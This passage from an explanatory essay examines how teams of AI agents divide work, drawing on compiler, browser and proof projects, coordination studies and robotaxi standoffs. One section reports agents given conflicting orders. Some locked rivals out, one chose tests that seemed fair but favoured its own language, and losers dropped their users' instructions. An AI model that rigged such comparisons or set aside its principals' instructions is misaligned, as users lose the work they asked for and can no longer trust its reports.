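Git breaks the tie without being an arbiter, as the lock file did for the two robots.

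Git would reject B's upload after any change to the shared version, even an unrelated one, so B has to look in the folder to find out whether the task is taken. Identical agents might also write exactly the same text in their files. Git would then combine the two without reporting a conflict, and B might mistake A's claim for its own. Each claim should therefore include something unique, such as the agent's number.

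### The same bug for everyone

At first, the compiler project was easy to divide because hundreds of tests were failing and each agent picked a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent worked on getting a different small open-source program to compile.

Then the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was one giant task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they were no faster than a single agent would have been.

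Carlini solved this by writing a new test program that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, a compiler known to work, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could narrow down the cause by compiling some of those files with GCC instead.

This worked because each agent drew a different set of files. Suppose 20 files trigger bugs and each agent tries the new compiler on a random 5% of all files. Each agent then hits one bug on average, and two agents share a bug only about 5% of the time. Carlini's quick test option had a similar effect because it ran a random sample of the tests that stayed the same for each agent but differed between agents.

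Agents can make the same choice even when they have many alternatives. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that began building a game at the same moment. Eighteen of them named their git branch (a separate line of work) "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents with no other way to coordinate flooded a shared job queue. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

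### Why one design worked

Git's tie-breaking can't explain the difference between the two projects, because Cursor's second design used essentially the same rule. It rejected any change based on an outdated version, and its agents still avoided hard tasks.

Cursor's agents ended up waiting because the lock covered the whole list of tasks, so one agent that failed to release it could stop all the others. An abandoned claim in Anthropic's folder blocks only one task. One of Carlini's agents accidentally shut down the loop that kept it running, but even if it had a claim at the time, the other 15 could have carried on with other tasks.

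The nature of the work probably explains the rest. Carlini's agents usually took the "next most obvious" problem, and Cursor's agents similarly preferred small changes. Small changes add up in a compiler with hundreds of failing tests, but Cursor's agents were building a browser. They needed someone to take charge of large parts of it, and no test showed which part came next.

The kernel episode is the best evidence for this. The agents, claim files and git did not change, but progress stopped when the work no longer came in independent pieces and resumed when Carlini split it again. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns*, a guide for developers, likewise recommends teams of agents for parallel, independent, long-running subtasks.

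Good tests made the pieces independent, and Carlini spent most of his effort on them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on each change. Cursor, by contrast, ran hundreds of agents and did better when it tolerated a small, steady number of errors. When it had required every change to be error-free, one typo could halt the system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way.

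Carlini also did some of a manager's work in advance. He assigned one agent to remove duplicate code, another to handle documentation, and others to work on speed and design, so the agents didn't work out their whole division of labour themselves.

None of these reports is a controlled test. Cursor changed its models and instructions while it was redesigning the team, so the planners may not account for all of the improvement. Carlini never ran the same project with a planner, which might have done better or worse. Companies also choose which projects to write about, and they are less likely to write about a team of peers that produced nothing useful.

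### A thousand agents and one lead

A much larger team at Anthropic did have a manager. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. In the prompt, the lead's job was to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were to expect work from the lead.

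The agents also claimed tasks in a shared database that could handle simultaneous entries from all of them. Either the lead's assignments or these claims can determine who does a task, so we can't tell from this run how the helpers would have managed as peers.

An earlier proof relied more on shared records. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof took 11 days. According to Martin, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that showed how each statement depended on smaller ones. Any agent could split a statement, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to prove. A researcher gave the team direction.

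The second team was about nine times as fast, but having a lead is only one possible reason. It also had 1,000 agents instead of dozens, a newer model, and 47 intermediate results that the first team had already proved.

### Managers and peers under the same conditions

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 settings between central and decentralised control, using the same five agents and model, Qwen3-Next-80B. At one extreme, a controller planned the work, chose agents and reviewed their results. At the other, each agent decided whether to answer a request, split it or pass it on. In the settings between them, a coordinator broke the question into parts and sent each part at random to one system or the other.

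The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the third column, the coordinator split the question into parts but sent almost all of them to the central system.

| Questions | Central | Central, question broken up first | Decentralised | Best setting in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 21.7 | 75.0 | 95.3 | 88.7 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9 | 60.0 | 48.1 | 66.7 |
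| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 66.2 | 82.4 | 84.1 | 85.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on similar questions | 70.5 | 83.9 | 64.3 | 84.8 |
| RBench-T (graduate-level problems) | 55.8 | 63.3 | 55.4 | 73.0 |
| SMFR (another reasoning set) | 24.3 | 41.1 | 4.2 | 41.1 |

A setting in between was best in five of the six rows, but this is weak evidence for mixing the two kinds of control. Breaking up the question raised the central system's score in every row except AIME, often by more than any later mixing did. The last column also shows the best of 13 settings after two or three runs each, so its scores are partly luck. Every setting in between had a coordinator, so only the fourth column shows agents without one. They did best on BBH and very badly on SMFR.

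In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) also found that the task mattered more than the structure. They gave teams and single agents matched computing budgets. In the decentralised teams, agents debated in rounds until they reached a consensus. The table shows how much better or worse each kind of team did than a single agent on four of the six sets of tasks.

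| Task | Central | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The two kinds of team are within ten points of each other in every row, but the rows differ from one another by more than 100 points. Financial analysis splits into separate lines of research, whereas crafting an object in Minecraft is a short sequence of steps, and the teams used much of their budget discussing it. The models date from 2025. Debating is also a different skill from dividing up work.

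Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, tested a design closer to Anthropic's folder of claims. In their system, DeLM, the first agent to claim a task from a shared queue gets it, and each agent can hold only one unfinished claim. Agents also post findings and failed attempts to a shared log. The software tracks which agents are still running, so the others don't wait for one that stopped before finishing its task.

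The researchers compared two such peers with a single agent and with a main agent that delegated to subagents. These are the results on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line:

| Model | Team | Correct | Minutes | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | one agent | 72% | 27 | $9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | main agent and subagents | 72% | 20 | $25.80 |
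| GPT-6 Astra | two peers | 85% | 17 | $13.65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | one agent | 82% | 131 | $20.31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | main agent and subagents | 80% | 139 | $30.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | two peers | 93% | 65 | $17.91 |

On one task, Claude's main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for subagents, which couldn't see each other's work and sometimes repeated it. Agents working as peers, without a manager, could notice an overlap themselves. In one run, two of them began adjusting the same parts of an optical device, until one saw the other's claim, stopped its own search and returned to a different part of the design.

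These gains depended on each peer knowing what the other was working on. When Mao and colleagues hid this information, the two peers, still without a manager, were slower than a single agent. The peers also started in different positions, because the first agent to begin chose its own part and listed the remaining work for the others.

This is good evidence that small teams can divide work without a manager, though the sample is small. The researchers chose tasks that took a single agent a long time, and the peers' accuracy with GPT-6 Astra varied considerably between runs. They tested at most four peers, all using the same model and working towards the same goal. Four peers were faster than two but slightly less accurate on these tasks, partly because a defect in one agent's work could spread to several finished solutions.

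Telling agents that they have a manager may do little by itself. Anthropic later compared three prompts for the game that 18 agents began under the same name. It told the agents to form teams in the first, specified which kinds of team to form in the second, and made a single agent the chief executive in the third. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad.

The choice of model mattered more. As groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of proposed changes that agents merged into the shared code fell sharply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while working on the same files.

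Many comparisons also have a hidden flaw, which is that the manager's better result may come from the extra information it gets by seeing more documents or making more tool calls than the agents in the rival team. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) kept the model, tools and prompt template the same across five kinds of team that forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. After correction for the number of comparisons, no two kinds of team differed significantly.

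### Different orders, different owners

All of these teams had a common goal, but Anthropic also gave three copies of a model conflicting orders. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce.

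In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents had no arbiter, so they agreed to test which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave way. This method wasn't entirely neutral, since an agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that seemed fair but that Rust would probably win. The losers also abandoned their users' instructions, which the users might not have wanted them to do. In other runs, the agents asked a human to decide.

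Agents that belong to different owners can meet on open networks such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) draws on Moltbook to discuss systems where coordination is supposed to emerge without a central orchestrator. But activity on such a network is hard to interpret. Thousands of agents might adopt the same phrase because they have formed a convention or because they run on the same few models. A better test would give agents with different owners a shared task and check whether they do worse when they can't see each other's posts.

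Driverless taxis from rival companies already have to coordinate when they meet on a narrow street. Most of the evidence comes from bystanders' videos, which show that standoffs happen but not how often, because people rarely post videos of cars passing smoothly.

In October 2026, a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab blocked one another on a street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. *无人驾驶名场面！* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays the account of the person who filmed it. The Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab backed up to make room, but repeated attempts didn't clear the street. The companies' cars had no way to communicate with each other. Unlike two robots meeting in a corridor, a car that yields to one of two others may block the second.

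Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, notes that companies trained their robotaxis to deal with human drivers, and that other robotaxis behave differently from humans. Robotaxis that meet on a public road therefore face the problem of cross-play.

Running the same company's software doesn't guarantee coordination either. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco (ABC30, *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco*, 2025). Two had touched while turning, which Waymo described as "minor contact at low speed" in a statement to KTVU (*Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*). The third stopped because they were in its way. The street cleared only after a Waymo employee arrived (Jalopnik, *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*). An expert quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff'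 in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* said that cars can lock up when each acts independently to stay safe. The collision makes this a less clear example of failed coordination, because a car may have good reason to stay put after hitting something.

An established convention can also fail when one car breaks it. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Waymo turned into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between it and another Waymo. The lane rule specified where each car should be, but not how the cars should get out once one of them was in the wrong place.
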